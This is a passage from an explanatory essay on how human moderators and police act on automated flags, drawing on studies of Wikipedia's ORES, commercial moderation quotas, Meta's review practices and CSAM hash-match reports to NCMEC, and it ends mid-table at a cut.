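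TeBlunthuis's blog post about the study explains how a biased model could still make outcomes less biased. Moderators were already watching unregistered editors closely, so flags on those editors' edits added little information. A flag on a registered editor's edit drew attention to an edit they would probably have missed. Suppose each group makes 100 damaging edits, and moderators working without flags find 80 of those by unregistered editors and 30 of those by registered ones. A biased model flags 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. If moderators also check every flagged edit, and the flags are independent of what they would have found anyway, they will find 98 and 72. The gap falls from 50 edits to 26, even though the model misses more of the damaging edits by registered editors.

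The results for user pages were the opposite. The yellow flag had a much larger effect on registered editors without a user page than on those with one, and widened the gap between them from under 2 points to almost 11. Flags therefore mainly exposed established editors only if "established" means having an account rather than having a user page. The study found no clear difference at the other two thresholds, partly because very few editors with user pages had scores that high.

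TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may not have been overprofiling editors without user pages, in which case the flag had no bias to correct. Flags may also reinforce some suspicions while replacing others. That would resemble selective adherence, since a flag on a newcomer's edit fits the belief that newcomers cause trouble.

### Why third editors undid fewer reverts

When a third editor undoes a revert, it suggests that this editor saw nothing wrong with the original edit. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone in this way fell from 3.08% just below the orange threshold to 2.81% just above it, and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red threshold. The share did not clearly change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without user pages.

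Moderators may have made better decisions because the flags directed them to edits that broke the community's standards. Another possibility is that third editors checked less carefully. Someone who sees the revert may also see the flag beside the original edit and take it as confirmation, much as participants in the Dianping experiment treated AI suggestions as proof that someone had already checked. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no independent judgement of the edits. Asking volunteers to rate a sample of reverted edits without seeing the flags would help to separate them.

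The number of mistaken reverts may have risen even if the decisions improved. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, moderators would revert about 335, and third editors would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, moderators would revert about 502 of 1,000, and third editors would undo about 14 of those. The number of harmless edits is nearly the same on both sides, so if undone reverts are a fair guide to mistaken ones, the false-positive rate went up. TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the smaller share of reverts undone above the threshold as evidence that the rate fell.

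This may still benefit Wikipedia's readers overall, since someone undid only about four of the 167 extra reverts. However, third editors surely miss some mistaken reverts, and earlier research found that newcomers are less likely to keep contributing after someone reverts their edits.

### Small wikis and busy articles

Halfaker led the development of ORES, so other researchers' work on the same flags is useful. In *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, Wang and Zhu (2022) applied the threshold method to four million edits from the 17 language editions that used all three flags. They asked whether the effect depended on community size and on how many people were editing an article.

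The effect of a flag varied with the size of the Wikipedia edition. In editions with fewer than 100,000 edits a month, a yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5, while in larger editions it had almost no effect. Red flags had the clearest effect in editions with more than 500,000 edits a month, where they raised the revert rate by about 3.6 percentage points. Wang and Zhu conclude that small communities use the flags to find anything that might be damaging, while large ones use them to find the worst edits quickly. This contrast is less certain for red flags, because their estimated effect in small communities was the same as in medium-sized ones but was based on too few edits to rule out chance.

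Yellow and orange flags had more effect on articles that few people had edited in the surrounding month. People who work on a busy article often check each other's changes, so a flag adds less there. Red flags increased reverts on quiet and busy articles alike.

The fairness result held only in part. Yellow flags again affected registered editors more than unregistered ones overall, but orange and red flags showed no clear difference. Wang and Zhu point out that about 95% of the edits with red flags came from unregistered editors, so those flags could expose few registered editors. Yellow flags narrowed the gap between the two groups in small communities, widened it in medium-sized ones and made no detectable difference in large ones. Wang and Zhu suspect that the model's accuracy for each group varied between editions, because each edition had its own training data.

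The two studies also disagree about how strong the effect is. Across all editions, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that a yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4, while Wang and Zhu estimated a factor of only 1.02. This may be because Wang and Zhu's model uses a single threshold for each flag in each edition. If a threshold changed during the period, they would have misclassified some edits as flagged or unflagged, which would hide much of the jump in the odds of a revert. The evidence that flags influence moderators is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of effect.

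### What communities could change

Wikipedia's volunteers had more say over their model than most operators do. They labelled edits in Wiki Labels, a tool that hid who made each edit so that prejudice against unregistered editors would be less likely to affect the labels. When volunteers explained that they treat vandals differently from newcomers who make honest mistakes, the engineers built a second model to predict whether an edit was in good faith.

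Volunteers also found errors that the engineers had missed. On Italian Wikipedia, one volunteer set up a page where others could list harmless edits that the model had scored as damaging. Within hours they had sorted the mistakes into themes, including corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha" as laughter, but in Italian it means "has". The engineers removed the word from the Italian model's list of informal words.

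After complaints that the ORES model was unfair to unregistered editors, the engineers rescored a set of edits as though unregistered editors had made all of them. In this test, an early version of the model rated nearly every edit as damaging. A newer type of model still distinguished good edits from bad ones, and the engineers switched ORES to it.

People who built tools on ORES could also request a threshold by describing the result they wanted, such as the highest recall with a precision of at least 90%. They could still choose badly, as a volunteer did on Spanish Wikipedia with PatruBOT, a program that automatically reverted every edit above a certain score. The threshold was far too low. Editors collected examples of the program's mistakes, agreed that it should stop, and had an administrator block it. A successor with a higher threshold replaced it in 2018.

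Halfaker and Geiger conclude from this case that people don't need an advanced understanding of machine learning to discuss how a community should use a classifier. The volunteers' subject expertise was enough to discover the problem with "ha", but fixing it took technical expertise. The ORES team, which never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers at a time, made the repairs and approved every model.

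### What replaced ORES

Wikimedia has since moved the ORES models to a newer service called Lift Wing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a task on Wikimedia's public tracker for technical work, presents a new model, Revert Risk, as the replacement for the damaging and good-faith models. One version works in any language, so it can flag edits even in editions that never had an ORES model. Wikimedia kept a version of ORES for older tools but removed the threshold search and the ability to rescore edits under changed assumptions, because the engineers saw no sign that anyone relied on them.

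Staff first favoured a single threshold of 0.95 for the new flags on all wikis. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, separate thresholds would have been easy to calculate but could be hard to maintain. By the time the flags reached 20 wikis, staff were calculating a threshold for each, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Epic] Recent Changes ORES Enabled Revert Risk Powered Filters Rollout Plan* (2025) shows.

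Communities have more control over Automoderator, which uses Revert Risk scores to revert the highest-scoring edits without human review. Each community sets its own threshold. Chris Albon, who worked on such tools at the Foundation, told archive.tw that Turkish Wikipedia's was around 0.985. In April 2026, developers were working on a mode that only logs Automoderator's decisions (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026).

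Predicting reverts is different from predicting damage. If moderators revert unregistered editors more readily than registered editors for edits of the same quality, a model that accurately predicts reverts will give unregistered editors higher scores. A revert also looks the same whether the editor was a vandal or a newcomer who made a mistake. The studies of ORES flags therefore can't show whether the new flags make moderation fairer.

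### When an unexplained flag makes moderation fairer

An unexplained flag seems most likely to reduce unfairness when it alerts moderators to one group's bad edits that they had been overlooking. In the 2021 study, the yellow and orange flags did this for bad edits by registered editors. A flag cannot do this, however accurate it is, if it falls almost entirely on people whom moderators already suspect. Moderators also need to be able to judge the edit themselves. On Wikipedia they can open any edit and see what changed, so they don't have to know why the model flagged it.

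Flagging edits can make outcomes more equal between groups and still be arbitrary for individual editors. By the 2021 estimates, two editors could make almost equally good edits, and the one whose edit scored just above the yellow threshold would be about three times as likely to have it reverted. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether thresholds are a fair way to direct moderators' attention. They point to Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism and encourages volunteers to start at the top. Edits with nearly equal scores therefore appear next to each other in the queue.

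## Commercial moderators working under time limits

Wikipedia's volunteers can open any edit, spend as long as they like on it and complain about the model in public. Commercial moderators, who often work for an outsourcing firm rather than the platform, can rarely do any of this.

*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) identifies 14 factors that influence whether people play a meaningful part in partly automated moderation. In interviews, moderators talk mostly about how long they have for each item, how their employer scores them, how much of the conversation they can see, and what happens when they disagree. The time available restricts all the other factors, so a moderator with three seconds left will not read a whole thread, even if it is one click away.

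### Nineteen seconds an item

Commercial moderators in India routinely get about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That allows about 19 seconds per item, or 17 if they take an hour's break. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 moderators in India who judged content from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

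Reports from other countries are harder to interpret. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports that one moderator told Equidem a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either the shift includes a lot of other work or one of the figures is wrong.

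Nineteen seconds is long enough for some items. The professionals in the Snapchat experiment took about 18 seconds per post, but they were reading short English texts. The moderators in India also dealt with audio, live streams and user profiles.

Suppose a moderator needs 10 seconds to accept a flag and 60 seconds to check it properly. If x is the share of items that get a proper check, then

10(1 − x) + 60x = 19.2

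and x is about 18%, or 276 of the 1,500 items. If 30% of the flags are wrong and the moderator can't guess which, those checks will reach about 83 of the 450 wrong flags. The other 367 will go through, however skilled the moderator is. Written reasons might help the moderator choose what to check, but if they added four or five seconds to every item, as they did in the BIASX experiment, the shift would be about two hours longer.

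Chatterjee watched some of the moderators work by screen-sharing and saw them choose items they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones. Removing a post took two steps in the software, while de-ranking it, which makes it less visible, took four. One audio moderator therefore skipped content marked for de-ranking, and impersonations often stayed up until someone else dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such content altogether. The two extra steps thus led to too little enforcement in some places and too much in others, which a more accurate model would not have prevented.

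Sixteen interviews cannot show how many decisions the quota changes, but an experiment could, and moderation companies sometimes allow experiments. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 199 people at a global moderation company, which found that seeing false claims at work made moderators more likely to believe them. A similar trial could give randomly chosen moderators twice as long for each item and compare their error rates with everyone else's.

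### What an accuracy target rewards

Moderators in India also had to be at least 95% accurate, according to the researchers' own article about their study, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025). *Engineered precarities* (2026), from Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes targets for volume and accuracy, with little tolerance for mistakes. An employer can measure accuracy only by comparing moderators' decisions with somebody's answers, so whether a target discourages careless agreement with the tool depends on where those answers come from.

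Suppose a tool flags 1,000 posts, of which 800 break the rules. A quality checker who can see the flags reviews the same posts and wrongly accepts half of the 200 mistaken flags, so the expected answer is "remove" for 900 posts. One moderator removes everything. Another judges each post and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the flag is correct.

| | Removes every flagged post | Judges each post |
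|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 800 | 950 |
| Decisions that match the checker's | 900 | 860 |

The moderator who never thinks about a post gets the better score. In general, let q be the precision of the flags, a the careful moderator's accuracy, and u the share of wrong flags that the checker also accepts. Removing everything earns q + (1 − q)u, and judging each post earns a − (1 − q)u(2a − 1). Deference therefore scores higher when

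u > (a − q) / (2a(1 − q))

With the numbers above, this happens once the checker repeats about 39% of the tool's mistakes. Checkers who cannot see the flags would probably repeat fewer of those mistakes. Neither moderator in the example reaches 95%, and the careful one could do so only by learning which wrong flags the checker tends to accept.

One moderator in the India study was told by her supervisor to make sure that no words the tool had highlighted in yellow remained on a profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering the context. She was following an instruction, whereas over-reliance is usually attributed to the operator's psychology, for example to anchoring. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process.

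Operators anywhere may follow a tool because they fear blame, but commercial moderators who miss their targets could also lose wages or their jobs. A message in one Indian work group told freelancers who could not complete their targets that they could leave. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of Equidem's findings, lists pay cuts among the ways employers discipline workers.

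### A post without its thread

Even a moderator with enough time may have nothing to check a flag against. In The Markup's *How Automated Content Moderation Works (Even When It Doesn’t)*, Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, said he could see almost nothing except the post itself, so he would not have noticed if someone had published a series of images that together spelled out a slur. Robert Gorwa, who studies platform moderation, had heard similar accounts and said that the full thread was usually unavailable. Meta declined to tell The Markup what Instagram's moderators can see.

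This is partly because of the software. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the tools that sort content into queues often separate it from the surrounding conversation. A comment such as "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or part of a video game that both people are playing. A moderator who sees only those words has none of the independent information that the Allegheny screeners could use to catch their tool's errors.

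### Forty-five flags on one speech

In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician addressing Pakistan's parliament. The politician described a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he counted himself among the guilty and said conditions in Pakistan would not improve until 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats were hanged.

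In *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on some of Meta's decisions, considered a news outlet's video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Between June and September, Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times and created a report each time, but ordinary reviewers looked at only two of the reports. One reviewer allowed the video, and the other decided that it broke the rule against inciting violence. It stayed up because the outlet was in cross-check, a programme that gives certain accounts an extra review. Meta's policy and subject experts then allowed it, and the Board agreed, because a news outlet was reporting the speech and the threat in the speech was figurative.

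Forty-five flags may be little better evidence than one, because a model that scans the same video again will repeat any mistake it made the first time. Repeated flags would add evidence only if they came from systems with different weaknesses, or if the post had changed.

The length of the video may help explain why the two reviewers disagreed. In the ten minutes needed to watch it all, a reviewer working at the pace of the moderators in India would get through 31 items. The caption and the text over the video both repeated the line about hanging, so anyone who only glanced at the post would have seen the most violent sentence without the speech around it. Meta's experts relied on that surrounding speech when they concluded that the threat was rhetorical. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale find it hard to distinguish real threats from figures of speech.

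Moderators often disagree even where no company sets a quota. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that volunteers disputed one case in seven. The result of a single human check on a flag therefore depends partly on which moderator reviews it.

Meta would probably have removed the Pakistani video after the second review if an ordinary account had posted it. Roughly this happened to another news outlet's report about the Taliban. The outlet was not on a similar list of protected accounts, and Meta removed the post after two reviewers wrongly found that it broke the rules. The post entered a queue for possible mistakes, but nobody looked at it again. The Oversight Board attributed this to Meta's limited capacity for that market and to its automated systems giving other posts a higher priority.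 An algorithm's ranking therefore affected whether anyone would correct the human error. Meta could not explain to the Board why the two reviewers had made the mistake, because moderators do not have to record their reasons beyond classifying the post.

### What subject expertise adds

More time and context help only people who understand what they are reading. In a study for CHI 2025, a conference on human–computer interaction, researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities asked what knowledge it takes to moderate posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes how seven journalists, activists and former moderators labelled Twitter posts over four months. Each week they judged 55 posts in no more than an hour, an average of up to 65 seconds each, and then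 met to discuss their disagreements.

Moderators needed to know more than the language to judge a post. In Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, the study's first author, Nuredin Ali, gives the example of "Woyane". In Tigrinya the word means "revolutionary", but other speakers may use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front, or for Tigrayans as a whole. An attack on a party may be permissible where the same attack on an ethnic group is not. Software that highlights the word does not show which meaning is intended, and a moderator from another region may not know that it has more than one.

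Among the experts, journalists were better at identifying misinformation, while activists were better at recognising slurs against particular communities. The group disagreed on 71% of the posts at first and on 40% after discussion. The discussion changed the outcome, as 51% of the resulting labels differed from those given by a simple majority vote.

The labels given after discussion may not be right, because a persuasive member can convince the others of a mistake. The group also had only seven people, and posts about a war are much harder to judge than those in an ordinary queue. Still, the result casts doubt on accuracy targets for this kind of content. If informed people still disagree about 40% of posts after discussing them, a moderator can score 95% only by predicting which answer the company has adopted.

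The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators, who worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company. The company tested applicants on well-known people and events, which anyone could look up. Because it was short of staff, moderators often handled posts in languages or dialects they did not know. The company settled disagreements by majority vote, so the largest ethnic group on a team won whether or not it was right. A moderator from the group under attack could be outvoted even when no one else on the team understood the post.

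### Thirteen moderators on their AI tools

In 2025 Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators, and all but one said that their tools made the job harder (*AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, The Star). Kevin (a pseudonym), who screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa for a contractor, estimated that his AI tool fails up to 70% of the time. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said that about 80% of the suggestions there were wrong and that "we don't even look at them."

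These figures are poor estimates of the tools' error rates. "Up to 70%" is an upper limit, and people remember absurd mistakes better than routine successes. It is also unclear what counts as a failure. In one of Kevin's examples, the tool pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. If the video broke a rule against dangerous driving, the tool flagged it correctly but gave the wrong reason.

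TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated decisions are correct is compatible with Kevin's estimate, because he sees the posts that the system did not settle by itself. His videos also come from a region with many languages that a model may handle poorly. TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was still at a very early stage, and AI has improved a lot since then. Kevin's employer could have tested his estimate by asking moderators to judge 200 random videos before they saw the tool's suggestions. If the tool had been wrong about 70% of them, its true error rate would probably be between 64% and 76%.

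The testimony is more useful as evidence of how the tools affect moderators' work, which a precision figure doesn't measure. Kevin spends time correcting the tool's labels that he could spend on more urgent problems. Michael Nkoko, who used to moderate for a Meta contractor, said that senseless automatic removals led to more appeals, while his daily quota still applied. TikTok, however, said that its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because software now handled more of them. That spares moderators some distressing work, even if the software's other suggestions are bad.

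Kadenova's team in Kazakhstan ignores its tool, so the tool contributes nothing to decisions. The moderator in India whose tool showed words in yellow always followed it, which made her review worthless as a check. Both habits save time because neither requires judging each suggestion. A quota makes either habit more attractive than selective reliance on the tool, which would improve decisions.

### Corrections without a reply

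Moderators have some influence on the models. Another of Bloomberg's interviewees, whom the story calls Peter, reported slurs the software had missed. The software eventually began to recognise a derogatory Hausa word for marginalised groups. Kevin enters very specific labels for everything he sees. He believes these labels train the system that will replace him, but his managers have never explicitly said so.

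This feedback channel is much weaker than the one Italian Wikipedia's volunteers had with the ORES engineers. Kevin can correct one label at a time, but doing so does not let him ask why the tool keeps misjudging children's ages or find out whether anyone has fixed the problem. If he is right about being replaced, he also has a financial reason to correct the tool less carefully, although he says he is meticulous.

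Outsourcing makes it harder to object. The moderators in the Tigray study said they had little opportunity to dispute a label, that the platform's representatives usually had the final say, and that complaints about the policy achieved little. Ali writes that moderators who object risk lower wages or losing their jobs. Chatterjee says work is so scarce in India that moderators are unlikely to complain, and that many are recent graduates who hope the job will lead to something better. A platform could therefore receive few complaints about a tool either because the tool works well or because contractors' staff are afraid to complain.

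### Meta's figures and its employees' accounts

Direct employees can also lose contact with the people who could fix a problem. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that in May 2026 Meta announced it would cut 8,000 jobs, some in the teams that deal with harmful content. Harrison Dupré reports that by November staff were describing "skeleton teams" to the Guardian, some with only half or two-thirds of their former members. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about an issue and discovered that they no longer existed.

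These employees say that the AI handles nuance poorly, while Meta reports 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Neither is a neutral judge. Employees mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, and they have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Meta chose the tests and has a great deal of money invested in the result.

Both sides could still be right. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language. The AI lowers this to 8% in the large languages, which account for 90% of decisions, and raises it to 15% in the small ones. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than before, even though speakers of the small languages face 50% more mistakes.

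To show whether this has happened, Meta would need to draw random samples of posts in each language, including posts that neither the AI nor a reviewer had removed. People who know the dialect would then need to judge the posts without seeing what the AI or a reviewer had decided. These judges should not be the reviewers whose decisions trained the model. If Meta introduces the new systems in some languages before others, it could also compare changes in wrongful removals between the two groups of languages, which would help separate the effect of the AI from that of a war or an election.

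Meta's two percentages measure how often decisions are wrong but not how long mistakes go uncorrected, so even good results would not address the employees' complaint that users struggle to get mistakes fixed. Depleted teams could take longer to fix mistakes even if the AI makes fewer of them. Assessing the complaint would require data on how long wrongly removed posts stay down and how many are never restored, including those whose owners did not appeal.

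The AI outperformed reviewers who were easy to beat because they had 19 seconds per post, couldn't see the conversation and didn't know the dialect. A fairer test would include reviewers who know the dialect, can see the conversation and have a minute for each post. The case for replacing reviewers would be much stronger if the AI made fewer mistakes than this second group. If it beat only the hurried group, Meta might reduce mistakes further by giving its reviewers more time.

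## Automated child-abuse reports sent to police

Online platforms in the United States must report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to police, who decide which to investigate. The officers usually specialize in crimes against children, but they did not build the software behind the reports, and the law sometimes bars them from opening the file it flagged.

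*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of this system. The researchers spent three days at NCMEC and interviewed 66 people, including 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff and eight people who had worked in US law enforcement. Nearly all the US officers specialised in these crimes, so the study may understate the difficulties of less experienced police.

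### One report's route

Suppose a user uploads an image to a photo-sharing site, and the site's software finds that the image's hash matches one on a list of known CSAM. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with companies. A match therefore applies an earlier human judgement to a new upload.

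That makes a match more trustworthy than most scores, but it can still be wrong. Some of Grossman and colleagues' interviewees doubted the quality of certain hash lists, and a perceptual hash can match two different images. When one company switched on PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hashing tool, it got so many matches in 90 minutes that its small team would have needed eight months to review them. Many were false. An employee who overrules a match after looking at the image can also be wrong. Platforms have complained that a listed image showed an adult when NCMEC had already identified the person as a child.

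The site sends the image to NCMEC, and the law lets it decide most of what else to include. It might give an email address that the user never had to verify. It might give the IP address of a recent login but not the one used for the upload, which police find more useful. It might also leave out the time zone or the conversation around the image. An investigator outside the US pointed out that a picture sent after "I am going to do this to your sports team" needs a different response from one sent after a threat to a child.

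NCMEC adds a probable location to the report, links to earlier reports with the same email or IP address, and sometimes the results of a search of public sources. It won't open an image before sending the report to US police unless the site has said that a person viewed the image or that it was public. NCMEC forwards many reports of known material within minutes, while others wait up to a few days for an analyst.

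The report then goes to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional bodies that support local police. The task force can check police databases that NCMEC cannot see, which may show that the suspect is a registered sex offender. It then closes the report, investigates it or sends it to a local department. Most task forces use older software that does not seem to show NCMEC's links between reports as clearly as NCMEC's own tool does, so two officers may unknowingly investigate the same person. Belgium's federal police once received more than 500 reports about one offender in five months.

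A local officer who decides to investigate usually needs a warrant to see the rest of the account. At the time of the study, platforms had to keep the reported material for only 90 days, so they sometimes had nothing left to hand over by the time the officer got the warrant.

### Files that police may not open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching private property, including private files. It does not restrict companies that voluntarily search their own services. Under the *private search doctrine*, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant as long as they do not go further, so an officer may open an image that a moderator has already opened.

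Reports are harder to act on when only software has examined the file. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, so NCMEC stopped opening files that platforms had not viewed. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open such a file, even though its hash matched known CSAM.

Other courts disagree. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), Google had matched a file in a man's email account to one that an employee had judged to be CSAM. A Florida police officer, who knew from the report how Google had identified the file, opened it without a warrant. The court ruled that the officer had learned nothing material that Google did not already know, because two files with the same hash are the same file.

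In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit had rejected this reasoning. It held that Maher kept his rights in his own copy because Google's employee had looked at somebody else's. A match might justify a warrant, but police still needed to get one. According to *CA11*, a legal blog's note on the Brillhart ruling, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits now accept a hash match as a private search, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth do not.

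The argument that police learn nothing new is stronger for exact matches than for approximate ones. In a Wisconsin case, nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the video. NCMEC had matched it to "visually similar files" that people had reviewed earlier, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The state's supreme court still ruled that police needed no warrant. The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, and Wisconsin opposed the request in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026).

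Courts have described Google's hash matching in different ways. The Eleventh Circuit understood that any alteration to a photo would change its hash, while the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Lowers* says that a match indicates the "same (or very similar)" image. An officer with a one-line note about a hash match may not know whether the images were identical or only very similar.

These rulings affect many reports. In 2023, task forces received 591,917 reports that NCMEC considered actionable and that contained at least one file. In 40% of them, the platform had not marked any file as viewed by its staff or publicly available. That is about 237,000 reports, or 11 a day for each task force.

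Platforms have good reasons not to open every file, since viewing abuse harms moderators and reviewing every known image again would take an enormous amount of time. But the "File Viewed by Company" box on the form does not reliably show whether a moderator viewed the reported file. Some platforms tick it if anyone has ever viewed a matching file, perhaps years earlier. One leaves it blank when a moderator stops a video as soon as abuse appears, because the box refers to the entire file. Some federal officers therefore get a warrant even when the box is ticked. Lexipol, which trains police, likewise tells officers that a hash match does not replace a warrant, although the conviction in Lowers stood.

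No one interviewed for the Stanford study reported a judge refusing a warrant to open a reported file. Some task forces apply for "batch warrants" that cover hundreds of unrelated reports at once. As with the 95% figure for Spanish police, the approval rate alone can't show that judges approve warrants without scrutiny, since a match to known CSAM is strong evidence. The delay from seeking warrants is easier to establish, and it makes finding the most serious cases quickly harder for officers.

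### Reports that look alike

An officer who opens the file often still cannot tell what to do next. Grossman and colleagues describe two indistinguishable reports, each about a person who uploaded a single image. Investigating one leads nowhere, while investigating the other reveals that the uploader is abusing a child. In a real case, a report about a single image led to five arrests.

More accurate detection would not solve this problem. The software determines what a file contains, but the officer needs to know what the person who uploaded it is doing. Officers therefore rely on other clues, such as a familiar name or a suspect who works with children. One interviewee described holding a finger up "to feel the wind". Estimates of the share of task-force reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. The share of flags that are correct may be different, because a correct report doesn't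 always lead to an arrest and police never fully investigate many reports. Without full investigations, nobody knows how many of the neglected reports concern a child in danger. A task force could estimate this by fully investigating a random sample of its low-priority reports.

More information about the suspects would help an officer choose between two similar reports. By 2020 NCMEC had commissioned software to check whether a reported IP address had also shared CSAM on file-sharing networks. A match would give the officer a reason to start with that report. More than three years later, NCMEC had not yet connected the software to its systems, and it had trouble keeping technical staff because technology companies paid more.

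A single detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about nine per working day. Many contain memes, images that people share as jokes but that still meet the legal definition of CSAM. If the platform ticks a box labelled "Potential Meme", NCMEC marks the report as informational and US police can usually ignore it. Otherwise an officer has to process it. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes one detective's morning, based on the same interviews, and estimates that closing three reports of a familiar meme takes 15 minutes. At that rate, 300 such reports in a year would take an office 25 hours. They would take far longer if the files were unopened and officers got warrants only to find the same meme.

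Small platforms often did not know which details mattered. One at first sent only login IP addresses. Another asked NCMEC three times how to make its reports more useful and got no answer. An employee at a company new to reporting told the researchers that it seemed best to over-report, but asked them whether that was right.

NCMEC explained the form in introductory calls but did not put its advice in writing. If it or the police told companies what to look for and report, a court might decide that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and exclude the evidence. Italian Wikipedia's volunteers could simply tell engineers that their model had mistaken a verb for laughter, but police who find a pattern of useless reports have to be much more careful about how they tell a platform.

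Even the feedback NCMEC was permitted to give could be too gentle. One platform had automatically submitted many files that its AI tool wrongly identified as CSAM. NCMEC wrote to the company about the errors, but so kindly that staff did not realise how serious the problem was. They investigated only when they heard that NCMEC would publicly list the company among those whose reports lacked actionable information.

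### Meta's tips in court

Meta's reports matter most because Facebook and Instagram together sent 29.3 million in 2023, about 81% of all reports from platforms. New Mexico sued Meta that December over child safety, and the quality of its reports became an issue at the trial in 2026.

Fallon McNulty, who directs NCMEC's work on exploited children, testified that she wrote to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with law enforcement. She said Meta kept sending the same viral images and memes (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). Other reports concerned hacked accounts but identified only the original owners, which led police to dead ends. About two-thirds of the country's task-force units had at one time declined to accept Meta's tips because of their quality.

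If so, the units probably lost good reports along with the bad, much like the moderators in Kazakhstan who stopped looking at their tool's suggestions. McNulty also said the quality and quantity of reports to the tipline had declined severely in 2024. But under cross-examination she said NCMEC had seen improvement over the last two years or so.

New Mexico officials described many of Meta's child-abuse tips as "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the company at times sending too many potentially useless tips.

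The law gives platforms a strong incentive to over-report. At the time of the Stanford study, a company that failed to report CSAM could be fined $300,000. Suppose a needless report costs the company $30 in staff time. By the threshold formula F / (F + M), a company that considered only these two costs would report anything with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being CSAM. This exaggerates the incentive, since the law requires companies to report only apparent violations that they know about. The calculation leaves out the time that police lose to needless reports, because the company does not pay for it.

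Sinha's argument explains why Meta reports a meme, but not why it would leave the meme box blank. The law requires a report and leaves most of the details to the company, as McNulty pointed out in her testimony. Meta could therefore have made its reports easier to sort without breaking the law.

Reports are harder to interpret when an account may have been hacked. An officer in the Stanford study often received reports from one platform that listed several password changes, which suggested to him that someone had hacked the account. He wanted the platform to say so, so that he would feel able to give the report lower priority. In fact, that platform listed password changes in all its reports. Some companies avoid such interpretations because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Others include them but tell police to verify them, and officers find one such company's detailed reports exceptionally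 helpful.

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, though some gets through. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that in August a judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards for young users, including a limit of 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict concerned Meta's public statements and its treatment of children, so it did not settle how far federal law was to blame for the useless tips.

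### Three ways a report can fail

Officers use words such as "trash" for reports that fail in quite different ways.

| Failure | Example | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The flag is false | Software mistakes an adult for a child | A way to check the flag |
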